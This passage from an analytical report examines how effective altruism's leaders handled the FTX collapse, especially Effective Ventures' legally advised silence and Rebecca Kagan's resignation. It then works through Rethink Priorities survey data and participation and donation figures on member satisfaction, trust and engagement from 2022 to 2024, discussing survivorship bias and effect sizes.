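Robinson's main defence of the original decision to stay silent is that the trustees and executives were deferring to lawyers. They had little legal experience and no time to form their own view, and deferring to experts is usually sensible in that position. Jason thought this principle weaker for a charity than for an individual, because lawyers concentrate on a client's legal risks and are badly placed to judge the health of a community. A client may also decide that something else matters more than legal risk. Habryka was blunter, telling Hashim that EA's organisations were not the movement, and that spending a few hundred hours in legal proceedings might be worthwhile if it helped people learn from what had happened.

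One commenter on MacAskill's reflections, who had spent 20 years in a multinational company, defended silence on reputational grounds. They argued that public soul-searching would sound like an admission of guilt, so EA should present itself as one of Bankman-Fried's victims. That argument is weaker once the public has connected EA to FTX, and newspapers had already done so. Jason added that companies which follow this approach also quickly remove everyone close to the scandal, without waiting to establish blame. Effective Ventures instead kept Beckstead, who had run the FTX Foundation, on both boards until August 2023. Rose and lincolnq (2023) reported in *Nick Beckstead is leaving the Effective Ventures boards* that he took no part in FTX-related business during that time, which eventually left him with too little to contribute.

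### Whether leaders could have said more

Effective Ventures may have applied the legal reasoning too broadly, even if the reasoning itself was sound. The best evidence comes from Robinson. He and his colleagues were fairly confident at the time that the policy was too strict. When they pressed their outside lawyers to explain a restriction, they often found that the advice was broader than necessary, and they repeatedly identified subjects that staff could safely discuss. They relaxed the rules slowly because the few people able to do the work were busy with other emergencies.

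Effective Ventures could also have described the policy itself much earlier. Two trustees, Rebecca Kagan and Owen Cotton-Barratt, had planned to do so, but both resigned soon afterwards. Robinson meant to finish their drafts but put them aside. He now thinks the charities should have been clearer in public. They also did not explain the later changes well to their staff, and some people stayed quiet about subjects the rules allowed them to discuss.

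Everyone involved also misjudged how long the proceedings would last. Staying silent until January seemed to carry little risk, as did each short extension after that. MacAskill said he wished he had assumed from the start that the proceedings would take years, but he still felt "pretty clueless" about what the right decision would have been. If he had expected a 17-month delay, he would have had a stronger reason to publish a short, carefully checked statement explaining why he could not yet answer questions.

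Others remained quiet after MacAskill returned to public discussion. A reader of Kagan's later statement argued that, once MacAskill had spoken, legal advice could hardly prevent most other people from doing so. MacAskill still saw a risk of unjustified lawsuits against him and others, and he said that some people preferred not to talk for the sake of their own wellbeing. Apart from any legal concern, some leaders told Robinson that they were reluctant to post on the Forum because of how its users treat people in charge.

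### Rebecca Kagan's resignation

Members could learn little even about an open disagreement such as Kagan's. In April 2023 *Updates to the Effective Ventures US board* (2023) announced that she had resigned from the American board because she disagreed with the boards' strategy and approach over the previous few months. The charity said that she planned to give a fuller account and that it would welcome one.

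Kagan published a short statement, *Quick update on leaving the board of EV* (2024), almost a year later, on 3 April 2024. She said she had decided against writing more because it would have been very hard on her and, she believed, would have made no difference. She did not mention legal advice. She had resigned over significant disagreements with the board and with EA's leaders, particularly about their actions before and after the FTX collapse. In her view, some leaders had ignored warning signs about Bankman-Fried, promoted him and shown no interest in reform or investigation once the fraud came out.

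Kagan supported the boards' decisions to repay the FTX estate and break up Effective Ventures. But she considered the Mintz investigation too narrow because it dealt mainly with the charities' legal exposure. Effective Ventures also kept most of the results private. She wanted outsiders to investigate the wider community's mistakes and publish their findings, and she wanted it to be clear who, if anyone, leads EA.

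Robinson, by then also head of CEA, replied that he had contacted her and would respond properly when he had time, as he was starting a planned six-week break. He gave a longer answer in October. He doubted that a public inquiry would work, because people would share sensitive information only in confidence, and an investigator who respected that could not publish enough to convince sceptics. The Mintz investigation and related work had already cost over $750,000 in legal fees.

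That objection is fair against an inquiry that promises to uncover everything, but weaker against a more modest one. Leaders could have told an outsider which decisions they made and what they would now do differently, and the outsider could have published a summary naming only those who agreed to be named. This would not have satisfied everyone, but it would have given members an account that did not come from the organisations under criticism.

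### What can be shown about trust

Robinson had helped to run the restrictions and had reason to defend them, so his view that they reduced trust deserves weight, though it does not show by how much. Members have complained about transparency and leadership in surveys, but no survey separates the effect of the silence from the effect of the fraud.

The effects of the leaders' silence are hard to separate from those of the FTX scandal itself, because the two coincided and involved the same people. MacAskill had advised the Future Fund and was among the slowest to speak. Karnofsky spoke within months, and commenters knew of no FTX money going to his organisation. If members came to trust Karnofsky more than MacAskill, either difference could explain it. If trust kept falling during 2023, the cause could be the silence or that year's other scandals.

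A better test would compare organisations with similar ties to FTX but different policies on speaking publicly. Effective Ventures could be compared with other charities that had received similar sums, if someone had measured trust in each before and after the collapse. Another test would have been to survey the same members shortly before and after MacAskill's statements of April 2024, asking about him and about leaders who had said nothing new. If only trust in MacAskill rose, speaking probably helped, though an earlier statement might have had a different effect.

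Researchers could still test the effect of silence with an experiment. They could give randomly chosen people the same description of a charity caught up in a donor's fraud and vary only what its leaders did next: publish a full account, explain why they could not speak, or say nothing. The second version matters most for judging Effective Ventures, which could have explained its silence without discussing its dealings with FTX. Answers about a fictional charity would only roughly indicate how people felt about leaders they knew, but the experiment would separate the effect of the leaders' silence from the effect of the fraud.

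## Surveys of members, 2020 to 2024

Rethink Priorities asked effective altruists to rate the EA community before and after the FTX collapse. The average rating fell by roughly half a point on a scale from 1 to 10, and by late 2024 it had largely recovered among people who still responded. Members lost more confidence in EA's organisations and leaders than in its principles. Most people who had left the movement did not take part, so the results probably understate the damage.

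### How Rethink Priorities collected the answers

Effective altruism has no membership roll from which Rethink Priorities could draw a random sample, so the EA Survey is open to anyone. *Please Take the EA Survey 2024* (Sleegers and Moss, 2024) invited everyone who was engaged with the community, "however loosely". Highly engaged people are still more likely to answer. Nobody knows the movement's make-up, so Rethink Priorities cannot tell how well the respondents represent it.

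| Survey | Dates | Respondents | Who could answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 EA Survey | 31 October 2022 to 1 January 2023 | 3,567 | Anyone |
| FTX questions | December 2022 | 1,312 | 1,012 people taking the EA Survey, and 300 through a separate link for those who had already taken it |
| Follow-up | 11 December 2023 to 3 January 2024 | 398 | Earlier respondents reached by email, and readers of a Forum post |
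| 2024 EA Survey | From 9 December 2024, with a planned close on 31 December | 2,078 in the demographic report | Anyone |

Rethink Priorities published the FTX questions and their results in *FTX Community Response Survey Results* (2023). It wrote the questions with CEA, which was itself one of the organisations they covered. In replies to readers, the researchers said that 80.1% of the people who saw the extra questions had agreed to answer them. Before the FTX questions existed, 83.1% had agreed to answer other optional questions, so few people seem to have avoided the subject. Men were more likely than other respondents to answer the FTX questions (81.9% against 76.3%), but less likely to answer the earlier optional ones. Men were also less worried on several points, so the results may slightly understate members' concerns.

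The follow-up is much weaker evidence because it had only 398 respondents. About 1,600 people had agreed to receive it, so at most about a quarter of them answered. Rethink Priorities had hoped to run it by the middle of 2023. The delay left no measurement for most of that year, when several of the other scandals became public.

The number of survey respondents is a poor measure of membership, because it also depends on how long each survey stayed open and how hard organisers promoted it. The 2024 survey had 42% fewer respondents than the 2022 survey, but the 2022 total was unusually high. The number of people who answered the question about gender was 2,651 in 2018, 2,111 in 2019, 1,621 in 2020, 3,245 in 2022 and 1,916 in 2024.

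The 2024 survey appears to be the latest with published results. Rethink Priorities released the findings on demographics in February 2025, on satisfaction that October and on causes that December. As of February 2026, the Forum's index of these reports, *Effective Altruism Survey*, listed no newer survey. Ballan still presented the 2024 findings as recent that month in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* Rethink Priorities had planned a short supplementary survey for 2025 and the next full one for 2026.

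Lack of money has been one obstacle. In *2024 version of the EA Survey*, Rethink Priorities publicly appealed for half of the survey's budget, because the EA Infrastructure Fund had covered only the other half. *How Are EAs Really Doing?* (Reason, Inga and Torres Latorre, 2026) recruited people for a separate survey by Rethink Wellbeing, on mental health and productivity.

### Satisfaction before and after the collapse

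| When people answered | Average satisfaction | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2020 | 7.26 | 2020 EA Survey |
| October to December 2022 | 7.16 | 2022 EA Survey, all respondents |
| After the collapse in 2022 | 6.95 or 6.99 | 2022 EA Survey, later respondents |
| December 2023 to January 2024 | 6.77 | Follow-up |
| Late 2024 | 7.11 | 2024 EA Survey |

The 2022 average of 7.16 combines answers from before and after the collapse. People who answered afterwards averaged 6.95, so those who answered earlier must have averaged more than 7.16. After adjusting for how engaged people were, Rethink Priorities found that satisfaction was slightly higher than in 2020 at the start of the 2022 survey, and lower than in 2020 after the collapse. This drop is measured from a high point, as with other measures of EA.

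The follow-up report gives 6.99 rather than 6.95 for the period after the collapse. The difference probably comes from the cut-off date or from which answers the researchers included. For the follow-up, they used 7 November, when the price of FTX's own token collapsed, and found that other dates did not materially change the trend.

Rethink Priorities also tracked satisfaction by the day people answered. Satisfaction fell at every level of engagement, so the average did not fall only because engaged members tend to answer early and give higher ratings. One reader noticed what looked like a slight decline before the collapse. Sleegers, one of the researchers, attributed this to fitting a smooth curve to data that included the later, lower ratings, since answers from before about 9 November showed no such decline.

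Sleegers was more concerned that the crisis might have led unhappy people to take the survey, which the design could not rule out. He still thought it fair to conclude that the crisis had lowered satisfaction, because respondents also reported lower trust and new concerns that they attributed to FTX. This conclusion is reasonable, though the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

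#### What people remembered

In December 2022 Rethink Priorities asked people to rate their current satisfaction and, from memory, their satisfaction at the start of November. Current ratings averaged 0.54 points lower, and the median fell from 8 to 7.

This comparison relies on people's memory, which proved unreliable. *Updates on Community Health Survey Results* (Moss, Elsey and Sleegers, 2024) matched some of the follow-up respondents to their answers from 2022. They recalled their rating shortly after the collapse as 6.9, but had given 7.4 at the time. This 0.5-point error is about as large as the entire fall reported in December 2022, though people then had to remember back only a month instead of a year.

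Recorded and remembered ratings show opposite trends during 2023. Recorded satisfaction fell by 0.22 points between the end of 2022 and the follow-up, but people remembered their earlier satisfaction as 0.27 points lower than their current level, which implies an improvement.

People may have misremembered. Alternatively, Moss and colleagues suggest that people asked about the time "shortly after" the collapse may have thought of a later moment, when they knew more about the fraud. In that case, satisfaction would have reached its lowest point some time in 2023 and partly recovered by December. This is plausible, since the 2022 ratings fell further some weeks after the news broke. But nobody measured satisfaction at the supposed low point, and the recorded ratings deserve more weight than the memories.

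#### The same people compared with everyone

Among respondents whose answers could be matched across the two surveys, satisfaction fell by 0.41 points, nearly twice the 0.22-point fall among all respondents. Comparing the same people means the 0.41-point fall can't be due to different people answering the second survey.

The matched group was small, so its true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.86 points, compared with 0.05 to 0.41 for all respondents. Moss and colleagues also expressed the falls as Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the ratings. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The fall was 0.13 for all respondents and 0.26 for the matched group, though the matched group's range on this measure narrowly included no change.

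The matched respondents were also atypical, since their satisfaction had started at 7.4, well above the 6.99 average for everyone who answered after the collapse. Their ratings show that individuals became less satisfied, but do not reliably indicate average satisfaction across the movement.

#### The recovery by 2024

Average satisfaction rose from 6.77 in the follow-up survey to 7.11 in the 2024 survey a year later, and the share of respondents giving a rating of 8 or more rose from under 40% to about 47%. These figures suggest a recovery, but part of the rise could come from the change of sample, because the follow-up reached people through fewer channels. Satisfied people were overrepresented among respondents who came to the follow-up by email, and less satisfied people among those from elsewhere, mostly the Forum, so it is hard to know which way its average was skewed.

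The full surveys of 2020, 2022 and 2024, which are easier to compare with one another, show a slow decline in the average from 7.26 to 7.16 and then 7.11. Rethink Priorities described the decline since 2020 as not significant, but that may depend on a misprint. The plausible range it gave for the 2024 average was 7.03 to 7.34, although such a range should extend about equally far on both sides of 7.11. If the upper limit should be 7.19, the decline of 0.15 points since 2020 would be statistically significant by a simple test, though still small.

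### Which parts of EA members stopped trusting

A member can lose confidence in EA's leaders and still accept its ideas. In December 2022 Rethink Priorities asked separately whether the crisis had given people concerns about four parts of EA:

| Part of EA | Share with concerns because of FTX |
|---|---|
| Meta organisations | 58% |
| The community and its norms | 55% |
| Leaders of meta organisations | 48% |
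| Principles or philosophy | 25% |

Most respondents (66%) disagreed that FTX had given them concerns about EA's principles, while 25% agreed. American Catholics likewise largely kept their beliefs after the abuse scandals. Some of the respondents who agreed may have worried that EA's principles had helped Bankman-Fried justify the fraud.

More respondents reported new concerns about the leaders of meta organisations (48%) than a substantial loss of trust in EA's public figures or leaders (31%). The trust question excluded FTX and Alameda employees from those figures and leaders, so the 31% were not simply reporting that they no longer trusted Bankman-Fried.

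At that stage, 47% of members thought the community had responded well and 21% disagreed. While 39% wanted the community to look very different because of the crisis, 42% did not. Some members (13%) agreed that the crisis had substantially harmed their mental health in the short term, and 4% expected long-term harm.

A year later, after the changes made during 2023, 46% wanted further change and 26% did not. The questions were worded differently, so comparing the two results cannot establish how much opinion changed.

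Michael Plant, an EA researcher, described his own loss of trust in a June 2023 comment on West's *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* (2023). He had expected leaders to take charge, say what needed to change and change it. Instead, several had stopped communicating and cited legal reasons that he found implausible. His account supports Robinson's belief that the silence reduced trust in leaders, but it is one member's experience.

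#### CEA, Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours

In a December 2022 survey by Rethink Priorities, large majorities of respondents said they tended to trust each of EA's best-known organisations. Trust was highest in Open Philanthropy, slightly lower in 80,000 Hours and lowest in CEA.

A year later, most respondents still trusted CEA, Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours. Trust in CEA and Open Philanthropy had fallen slightly. Trust in 80,000 Hours seemed to have fallen too, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Moss and colleagues could not match enough respondents between years to track individual opinions, so they compared everyone who answered in each year.

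Trust varied more between organisations than over time. Trust in CEA was 0.88 standard deviations below trust in 80,000 Hours and 0.81 below trust in Open Philanthropy. Trust in Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours did not reliably differ.

Effective Ventures' restrictions on discussing FTX applied equally to CEA and 80,000 Hours, so the restrictions alone cannot explain why members trusted CEA so much less. 80,000 Hours had also publicly promoted Bankman-Fried. The gap may have more to do with CEA's direct work with the community, which gives people more chances to disagree with it. It already existed in December 2022 and could be older than the scandal.

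#### A vacuum of leadership

In the follow-up, 41% agreed that "EA currently has a vacuum of leadership" and 22% disagreed. The most common answer was neither.

Moss gave this result little weight. He worried that the statement was leading and that generally unhappy people would agree with it whether or not they had been thinking about leadership. The statement was also only about the present, so the result cannot show whether members felt this way before FTX. Kagan's complaint that nobody knew who led EA shows that some people had this concern, but the true share may be below 41%.

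### Which members were most concerned

People who prioritized longtermist causes, including AI risk, were less concerned about FTX on every question. They were more likely to say EA had responded well, and less likely to want a very different community or to say they would avoid associating with EA. People who prioritized global poverty and mental health were more concerned.

Respondents who cared most about AI risk were, on average, among the least troubled, although they might have been expected to distance themselves first. But longtermists who had already left EA to work on AI under another name were less likely to respond. The researchers also grouped AI risk with nuclear war, pandemics and other threats, so the result does not isolate people in AI safety.

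In the 2022 survey, people who favoured longtermist causes tended to be more satisfied with the community and more likely to expect to stay involved, though the correlations were modest (0.25 and 0.29). In 2024, people who gave AI risk a higher priority were still more satisfied, but the priority they gave it made little difference to whether they expected to stay. That could be an early sign that ties to EA were weakening, but the two surveys measured priorities differently, which may explain the change.

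*Gender.* Men rated the community 7.31 on average in 2022, and other respondents rated it 6.93. In 2024 the averages were 7.24 and 6.88, so the gap was almost unchanged. Satisfaction had fallen by similar amounts in both groups after FTX. In December 2022 men were less concerned than others about EA's principles and about the community and its norms, but the groups did not differ significantly in their concern about organisations or their leaders.

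Highly engaged members were more concerned than others about meta organisations and their leaders, but less concerned about EA's principles. They also trusted CEA less and Open Philanthropy more. They knew the organisations better, and some had worked with the people involved, so leaders' failures would have affected them more directly.

In late 2022, more engaged people were more satisfied. By the time of the follow-up, moderately and highly engaged members gave similar ratings, which implies that satisfaction fell more among the highly engaged. In 2024 the highly engaged were ahead again, by 7.33 to 6.83. That half-point gap was close to the gap in the whole 2022 survey, so the larger fall among the highly engaged seems to have been temporary, at least among those who stayed.

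In December 2022, Rethink Priorities found that FTX's collapse had lowered satisfaction across the community, with no significant difference between groups in the size of the drop. Longtermists and men started out more satisfied and were less worried.

### What members were unhappy about in late 2023

In the follow-up, Moss and colleagues asked people to give reasons for any dissatisfaction and say how important each was. Of the 398 respondents, 304 wrote an answer. Those who did rated the community more than a point lower on average than those who left the question blank. The researchers sorted the answers into categories, and one answer could belong to several.

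| Reason | Named as very important |
|---|---|
| How EA chooses between causes | 22% |
| Leadership | 20% |
| Justice, equity, inclusion and diversity | 19% |
| Scandals | 18% |
| Too much focus on AI, existential risk or longtermism | 16% |

FTX was by far the most commonly cited scandal, at 13%. The OpenAI board crisis was second at 4%, although it had happened only weeks before. Harassment accounted for 3%, Nonlinear for 1% and Wytham Abbey for less than 1%. When the researchers also counted less important reasons, diversity was the most common, at 38% of answers.

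These figures may understate how much FTX contributed to dissatisfaction, because the categories are not independent. The leadership category included complaints about leaders' involvement in controversies and their lack of transparency, many of which may have come from the handling of FTX. Someone who wrote only that leaders had been evasive would be counted under leadership and not under scandals.

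People had also complained about causes and diversity for years. The user AnonymousEAForumAccount pointed out in a comment on the results that it is not obvious why old complaints should have made people less satisfied than in 2022. Moss thought FTX might have made members more receptive to these complaints. He believed much of the community had previously assumed that the main organisations knew what they were doing. Another explanation is that hostility to some EA ideas had been growing since before MacAskill's book, and reached a critical point with the publicity for the book and then the collapse of FTX.

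About 68% of the people who complained about how EA chose its causes said it focused too much on AI, existential risk or longtermism. Many of the rest wanted more attention for animals and global health. So some of the later tension between AI safety and the rest of EA came from a disagreement about priorities that would have existed without Bankman-Fried.

The most engaged members cited leadership and scandals more often than anything else. Men were also more likely to mention them, while women and other respondents more often mentioned diversity, the choice of causes and the focus on AI.

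### Changes in involvement

In the same survey, 39% of respondents said they had become less engaged with EA over the past year, 29% said they had become more engaged, and 31% reported no change. The gap between those who became less engaged and those who became more engaged was about 10 percentage points, with a plausible range of 3 to 18.

Scandal did not necessarily cause this. Most respondents had come from the 2022 survey, so the follow-up had few newcomers, who are the people most likely to be getting more involved. Established members may drift away in any year as they start jobs or families. Answers to a similar question from before the collapse would help show how unusual the 39% was.

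Respondents also reported specific changes. The most common was to stop using the name "EA" while still promoting its ideas (31%). Another 15% had temporarily stopped promoting EA, and far fewer had given up an activity altogether:

| Activity given up | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Taking part in online EA spaces | 6.8% |
| Promoting EA ideas or projects, permanently | 6.3% |
| Attending EA events | 5.5% |
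| Working on EA projects | 4.3% |
| Donating to EA projects | 2.5% |

The smallest of these figures represents about 10 people. Most of the changes were common only among people who rated the community below the middle of the scale, but dropping the name was also common among satisfied members. Moss thought these members might fully support EA but consider promoting it unwise during a period of bad press.

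Large majorities of respondents still thought they would probably be involved in three years' time (84.1% in 2022 and 85.9% in 2024). These intentions are only weak evidence of retention, because people who had already left did not answer the surveys.

### How survivorship bias can hide a fall

Survivorship bias arises when only those who stayed answer a survey about why people leave. It can also make a community look happier than its members have been. Suppose 100 members rate their satisfaction at 7.2 on average, and 15 of them, who each gave a 4, leave. If the other 85 then each lower their rating by half a point, the average still rises to about 7.26.

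The 100 ratings originally add up to 720, an average of 7.2. The 15 people who leave account for 60 of that, so the remaining 85 ratings add up to 660, an average of 7.76. After those 85 people lower their ratings by 0.5, the average is 7.26. A survey would show no fall, although 15% of members have left and everyone else thinks worse of the community. If the 15 had stayed and kept giving it a 4, the average would have been about 6.8.

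More generally, when a share *p* of members leave who rate the community *L*, and the average was *M*, their departure raises the average by:

*p* / (1 − *p*) × (*M* − *L*)

In the example this is 0.15 / 0.85 × 3.2, or 0.56 points, slightly more than the half-point fall among those who stayed.

The opposite bias is also possible, because angry people may be more eager to answer. Suppose 20 members give a 4 and 80 give an 8, so the true average is again 7.2. If 60% of the unhappy members answer but only 30% of the happy ones do, the survey average is 6.7, which makes the community look worse than it is. Rethink Priorities considered both biases plausible.

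The people missing from the follow-up survey seem to have been, on balance, less satisfied than those who answered. Follow-up respondents whom the researchers could match to 2022 responses had been more satisfied than average in 2022. *Positive effects of EA on mental health* warns that the 2022 survey may have the same bias, because people who leave after bad experiences are less likely to answer.

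AnonymousEAForumAccount saw another sign in the ratings that dissatisfied people had left the community. Between late 2022 and late 2023, fewer people gave the community a 9 or 10 and more gave it a 3, 4 or 5, but the number of 2s hardly changed and almost nobody gave a 1 any more. If satisfaction was falling across the community, the lowest ratings should have become more common too, unless the people who would have given them had left. AnonymousEAForumAccount proposed using the shortage of low ratings to estimate how many people had left. Moss thought the idea was neat but the follow-up survey was too small for it, because so few people gave the lowest ratings in either year.

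Turnover between full surveys could substantially bias comparisons between them. More than three-quarters of the people whom Rethink Priorities could potentially track from 2022 did not reappear in 2024. Most of them probably had not left EA, since many people skip a survey or use a new email address. But a difference in satisfaction between those who returned and those who didn't could easily outweigh the small changes in the averages.

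People on the political left made up a smaller share of respondents in 2024 than in 2022. Much of the change came from people who moved to the centre-left, as 27% of the left-wing respondents from 2022 who answered again in 2024 did. About 77% of left-wing respondents from 2022 did not answer again, compared with 73% on the centre-left and 74% in the centre, so there is little support for one reader's suggestion that the scandals had driven out people on the left.

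New members also affect the average. People who joined in 2024 rated the community 7.55, while those involved since before 2010 rated it 6.25. The average can therefore stay steady even if the movement loses much of its experience, as long as enthusiastic newcomers replace the disillusioned long-time members who leave.

### Was the fall small or large?

Rethink Priorities called the drop in members' satisfaction in December 2022 "significant, but small" and stressed that they were still satisfied on the whole. In June 2023 West, who worked at CEA, concluded that FTX had not affected sentiment towards EA much overall. His summary also covered surveys of students and the general public, most of whom had hardly heard of EA, so his conclusion was better supported for outsiders than for members.

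Sarah Levin replied that the fall among members was large for this kind of scale. In her experience, averages on such questions nearly always lie between about 7 and 9.5, because people who would give a community a 3 do not usually stay to answer its surveys. A fall of half a point is a fifth of that range. By late 2023, EA's average was 6.77, below that range.

Jamie Elsey of Rethink Priorities then compared individuals' ratings for before and after the collapse. The rating fell for 43% of the 951 people with both, stayed the same for 53% and rose for 4%. Two-thirds of the falls were of one point, and another 22% were of two. Most of the earlier ratings were probably given from memory, so they may exaggerate the change.

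Elsey converted these results into a probability of superiority, roughly the chance that a member would report having been more satisfied before the collapse if forced to choose. He counted everyone whose rating fell and half of those whose rating stayed the same:

42.7% + 0.5 × 53.2% = 69.3%

The result was 69.3%, compared with the 50% expected if FTX had made no difference. Elsey converted this to an effect of about 0.7 standard deviations, which is between medium and large by the usual rule of thumb. He advised people not to rely on such labels and to think about what losing a point would mean to them.

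The effect is much smaller when the average fall of 0.54 points is compared with the spread of ratings in the 2022 survey. Those ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.7, so the fall was only 0.3 standard deviations. Two in five members' ratings fell by one point, which is modest compared with how widely members already differed in satisfaction. Elsey's figure is larger because it reflects how consistently ratings moved in the same direction, with very few people becoming more satisfied.

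After the follow-up, AnonymousEAForumAccount estimated that satisfaction had fallen by 0.7 to 1.4 points since before the collapse. The lower end is plausible, because adding the remembered fall of 0.54 to the recorded fall of 0.22 during the next year gives 0.76. That total depends partly on people's memories, however, and the recorded fall from the 2020 average was 0.49. The upper end is harder to defend, because it combines the highest estimate for 2022 with the fall among the small matched group.

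AnonymousEAForumAccount also observed in March 2024 that the recovery some people expected had not happened. One of those people, Forum user Vasco Grilo, had guessed in June 2023 that the effect on satisfaction would be negligible within two years. His guess proved largely right in the 2024 survey, about 18 months after he made it, for the people who were still in EA and willing to answer.

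## Participation and donations after the collapse, 2022 to 2024

People who leave a movement stop answering its surveys, but organisations can still count how many unsubscribe from newsletters or stop donating. *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?*, published in October 2023 by AnonymousEAForumAccount, who later analysed the satisfaction ratings, gathered public data on participation and donations. Most of the measures had stopped growing or begun to fall at about the time FTX went bankrupt. People then argued mainly about how large the damage was and how much of it came from people thinking worse of EA.

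### The October 2023 figures

The figures came mainly from the dashboards of CEA and EA Funds, which pools donations and lets specialists choose the grants.

| Measure | Before the collapse | After the collapse | What the figures compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA Newsletter subscribers | Up 289 a month | Down 153 a month | Average net change, June 2020 to November 2022 and December 2022 to September 2023 |
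| Active logged-in Forum users | Up 143% in a year | No change in a year | October 2022 with October 2021; August 2023 with August 2022 |
| Monthly donors to EA Funds | Growth in every month since 2017 | Down about 10% in early 2023 and 20% by September | Each month with the same month a year earlier |
| New Giving What We Can pledges | Baseline | Down about 70% | Monthly rate in 2023 with 2022 |

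*The newsletter.* Between June 2020 and November 2022 the newsletter had lost subscribers in only one month, and then only four people. Subtracting the later average from the earlier one gives an estimate of the damage:

289 − (−153) = 442 subscribers a month

This assumes the list would otherwise have kept growing at its old rate. The list had clearly gone from growing to shrinking, but the losses over nine months came to only about 2% of roughly 59,500 people. Angelina Li, who ran CEA's dashboard, then found an error that had made the September count about 600 too low. Correcting it reduces the average loss to about 86 people a month. Li thought it more accurate to say that the total had been flat since mid-2023.

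*EA Funds.* Comparing each month with the same month a year earlier removes the effect of the giving season, when many people make their annual donations. The 2022 season was weak. In the previous five years, EA Funds averaged 36% more donors in December than in November, but in 2022 it had only 6% more. December 2022 donations were 2.6 times the average of the previous three months, compared with 5.2 times in 2021 and 4.3 times in 2020.

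The 70% fall in pledges excludes January 2023, when they were 80% lower than in January 2022. Only the figures up to March are actual monthly counts. For April to September, AnonymousEAForumAccount knew only that the total had grown by 131, and spread these pledges evenly at about 22 a month. Pledges were clearly low over those six months, but the data cannot show whether they had begun to recover during that time.

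Participation in CEA's online courses also fell. No course started in December 2022, so AnonymousEAForumAccount compared the January 2023 intake with the combined intakes of December 2021 and January 2022. Li projected that 1,155 people would attend at least one session of the introductory course in 2023, down 18% from 1,402.

By the summer of 2023, the hours people spent on the EA Forum had fallen back to about the level of April 2022. Part of this fall reversed an increase that the scandal had caused. *2022 was a year of continued growth for CEA and our programs*, a critical reply to CEA's review of that year, pointed out that some of the Forum's growth was due to the FTX catastrophe. The Nonlinear dispute produced another spike in September 2023, so high Forum traffic can be a sign of trouble.

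### Measures that held up or are hard to read

80,000 Hours did better than most of EA. Its website visits, newsletter sign-ups, podcast listening and applications for career advice all dipped in the first half of 2023 but recovered in the third quarter. Bella, who worked on outreach there, thought FTX was plausibly an important cause of the dip. But 80,000 Hours had also spent very little on marketing in late 2022, and its audience depends heavily on marketing. Bella believed its outreach team, with three full-time staff, was the largest of any EA organisation. After seeing these figures, AnonymousEAForumAccount added a note to the post saying that FTX did not appear to have had a big effect on 80,000 Hours.

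Conference attendance is a poor measure of interest because organisers choose whom to admit and venues limit numbers. EA Global London had more attendees in 2023 than in 2022, and attendees were about as likely to recommend it in both years. The conference in the San Francisco area did worse on every measure, but it had moved to a different venue and time of year and offered less travel funding. Attendance at the smaller EAGx conference in Berlin fell after its budget was cut, while EAGx Australia went from 284 attendees to 290. CEA (2023) counted 4,336 attendees across all its conferences by the middle of the year. Application numbers would be a better measure of interest. Benjamin Todd had heard that applications seemed unaffected, but CEA had not published the numbers.

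Web traffic is even harder to interpret. Views of the EffectiveAltruism.org home page nearly doubled between October and November 2022, to about 90,000, but many of the new visitors probably came because of news about the FTX fraud. Google searches for "effective altruism" also jumped, then returned to their early 2022 level by March 2023. One of the 19 related searches that Google listed for the first three months of 2022 was clearly negative, compared with eight of 19 for the summer of 2023. Those eight included "effective altruism cult", and four of them concerned FTX.

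Page views of the site's introduction to EA are a better indicator of interest in joining. In mid-2023 they were at their lowest since records began in 2017. The decline may have started in February 2022 and paused during the publicity around MacAskill's book, but this is hard to tell because a technical fault spoiled the data for March to May 2022.

### Whether 2023 was a decline or a return to normal

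Bella argued that late 2022 had been exceptional and that several measures had returned to their levels of 2021 or early 2022. AnonymousEAForumAccount replied that fast growth usually slows gradually, whereas Forum use had gone from rapid growth to no growth. The measures with older data looked worse than a return to normal, because the newsletter had gone from growing steadily to losing subscribers and the number of donors had fallen to about its 2020 level. Bella accepted that some of the data fitted this view better.

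Another commenter pointed out that public interest in AI risk had soared in 2023, which should have helped EA. On this view, even flat participation would mean that something had put people off EA. This follows only if people worried about AI would normally have come to EA. Some may have gone straight to AI safety organisations, in which case EA would have missed out on new recruits but not lost existing members.

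An annual average can rise even after growth has stopped. Suppose a website has 1,000 users in January, gains 100 each month until it has 2,100 in December, and then stays at 2,100 throughout the next year. Its average still rises 35%, from 1,550 to 2,100. This probably explains much of the 48% rise Li projected in the Forum's average monthly users for 2023, even though the number in August was the same as a year before.

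The most reassuring figure in the debate has the same problem. Li combined data from 14 organisations and projected that the early stages of the engagement funnel would grow by 30% in 2023, after growing by 73% in 2022. West, then interim head of CEA, observed that CEA had historically aimed for 30%. But the average gave most weight to 80,000 Hours' newsletter, which Li expected to grow by 74%. Without the newsletter, and with the other weights unchanged, the projected growth is only about 5%.

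All five of the measures in Li's average that concerned EA by name, or CEA's own introductory services, were due to fall:

| Measure | Projected change, 2022 to 2023 |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia views of "Effective altruism" | −27% |
| Google searches for effective altruism | −21% |
| CEA's introductory online course | −18% |
| EffectiveAltruism.org home page | −3% |
| EA Newsletter | −1% |

The collapse inflated the 2022 figures for searches and Wikipedia views, which exaggerates the later falls. Even so, more people were finding EA-related career advice while interest in EA itself was flat or falling.

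West also wrongly guessed that Rethink Priorities' follow-up survey would find members' opinions closer to where they had been before FTX collapsed.

### The missing pledge drive and other explanations

Giving What We Can normally campaigns for pledges around the new year. In spring 2023, Todd suggested that the lack of a campaign explained much of the fall in pledges, and he expected a similar campaign the next December to bring similar results. Another Forum user doubted that the lack of a campaign could still affect pledges in February and March.

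Luke Freeman, who led Giving What We Can, wrote in a comment on *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?* that the board of Effective Ventures had told his organisation to pause its giving-season campaigns in response to the legal crisis. One reader asked what legal risk could come from encouraging people to give to a malaria charity, and argued that the board had made a strategic decision and called it a legal one. Freeman answered that an umbrella organisation in a crisis may not have time to review each project separately.

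Freeman thought that FTX had done much more damage than most effective altruists recognised, but that the post still overstated it. Pledges rise sharply after a popular podcast or book and then fall back, so a comparison with 2022 was bound to look bad. But daily figures showed a sharp drop in new pledgers and donors in mid-November. The book's release in August and September is unlikely to explain that drop, although the pause in campaigning may have contributed.

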